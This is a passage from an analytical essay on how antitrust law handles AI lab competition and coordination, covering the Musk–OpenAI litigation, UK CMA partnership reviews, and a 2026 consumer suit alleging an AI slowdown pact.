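The judge offered Musk an early trial on his claim that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and put the rest of the case on hold. *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft* (Atkins, 2025) reported that she stayed the antitrust claims indefinitely. According to Fortune (2026), Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial, which left two of the original 26 claims for the jury.

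Those two claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. On 18 May 2026, the jury found that Musk had filed them too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk announced an appeal and that the jurors had answered only the questions about timing. The verdict therefore has no direct bearing on exclusive investment deals.

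The trial may still have made the antitrust claims harder to win. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, reports that witnesses spoke at length about how fiercely AI companies compete, and that the judge said afterwards that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry". Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff has to show harm to competition as a whole, and losing one investor in a crowded, well-funded field hardly shows that. xAI's later fundraising has also weakened its claim of harm.

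Even so, Musk won an order in July 2026 that could lead to the court considering his antitrust claims, Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*. They noted the judge's scepticism and thought it unclear whether the claims could succeed. By then, more than a year and a half after xAI joined the case, there had been no trial on whether OpenAI told investors to avoid its rivals. A lab that had lost its funding in October 2024 could have closed long before that.

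ChatGPT subscribers have separately challenged an exclusive deal for computing power. Their *Class Action Complaint* (Bryant and others, 2025) alleged that Microsoft's cloud deal with OpenAI had kept OpenAI's prices high, at one point 100 to 200 times competitors' prices for the same amount of text. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused Microsoft's request to send the dispute to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

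### Shared directors and the UK reviews

Competition law also limits one way a shared investor can influence two labs or carry secrets between them. Section 8 of the Clayton Act forbids the same person to be a director or officer of two competing corporations above a modest size. xAI and its fellow plaintiffs complained about Reid Hoffman, who sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI until March 2023, and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft employee who attended OpenAI's board meetings as a non-voting observer until July 2024.

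Gonzalez Rogers dismissed this claim because both had left before the plaintiffs raised it, and there was no evidence that either would return. She didn't rule on whether a non-voting observer counts as a director, which matters because investors often ask for observer seats. Section 8 doesn't stop a fund from owning shares in both labs, or from hearing both labs' plans in private meetings.

In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at three partnerships under merger law. It can review a deal only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another and their British business is large enough. In September 2024 the CMA found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not meet the size requirement. In November it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. On 5 March 2025 it announced that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI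 since 2019 but had not gone on to acquire control, so there was no new merger to review. The CMA added that this decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

All three reviews therefore ended before the CMA assessed whether the terms harmed competition. The CMA did treat Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's staff as a merger, but cleared the deal in September 2024 because it did not consider Inflection a strong competitor.

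American agencies have not gone further. Prasad Krishnamurthy, a law professor at Berkeley, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* (2026) that the FTC had studied AI partnerships but had brought no enforcement action over them by May 2026. He thinks the agencies face a dilemma, because the companies with enough money to support an independent lab are often the ones it might displace. He suggests that if regulators barred Microsoft from investing in OpenAI, Microsoft might put the money into its own AI. Given how quickly Microsoft started its superintelligence team, a ban meant to protect competition could easily add another developer to the race.

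### When competition is the danger

Competition law is meant to keep companies competing hard. In several AI race models, hard competition makes a catastrophe likely, and the most effective remedy is for labs to agree on their pace. In Gan's illustrative scenario, coordination among three labs lowers the probability of catastrophe about three times as much as the loss of one of them.

American courts are unlikely to accept safety as a defence for limiting competition between AI labs. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society that barred its members from competing on price because, it said, competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court held that defendants cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that anyone who believes this should take the argument to Congress. A leading lab therefore could not defend exclusive deals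 by saying the world is safer with fewer labs, and a group of labs would have trouble defending a slowdown by saying racing is dangerous.

Four consumers are testing the second case in court. On 18 September 2026 they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI business), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how they built the complaint from public statements. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written in an essay that labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

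The consumers treat the essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as acceptance. They want an injunction and three times their losses, arguing that a subscription is worth less if the model behind it improves more slowly. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They also do not object to AI companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally protects companies that lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition.

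The suit has weaknesses. Several executives can favour a slower pace without having agreed to one, and work on safety could mean sharing test results without delaying any product. The subscribers would also have to show that the models improved more slowly than they otherwise would have. But the subscribers allege a direct agreement between competitors, which xAI's claim lacked. If the labs made such an agreement, a court could treat it much more severely than separate promises from investors.

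The law is therefore harder on open coordination than on private exclusion, although the race models suggest that coordination would reduce the danger far more. Open coordination is also easier to challenge in court. Four subscribers could base their complaint on press reports and executives' statements, while Elon Musk's company could not find one investor willing to describe what OpenAI had asked for. Labs that want to stay within the law have little official guidance, because the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Krishnamurthy notes that they have not replaced them.

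AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is whatever protects a leading company from newcomers. The objection is serious because leading labs that agreed on a pace could also preserve their lead over everyone else, particularly if the agreement came with testing requirements that small labs could not afford. An exemption broad enough to cover prices or investors would be worse. The waiver in Amodei's essay was much narrower and applied to certain safety conversations.

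Congress has permitted supervised coordination before. Under the Defense Production Act, companies that carry out a voluntary agreement approved by the government have a defence against antitrust suits. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let medical suppliers plan together during the pandemic. An exemption for AI could work similarly, with officials present at the meetings, a fixed end date, and terms that limited the pace of development but left labs free to compete on price and to raise money from anyone. When a lab and its investors make a promise to each other, nobody outside the deal has the chance to set such conditions.
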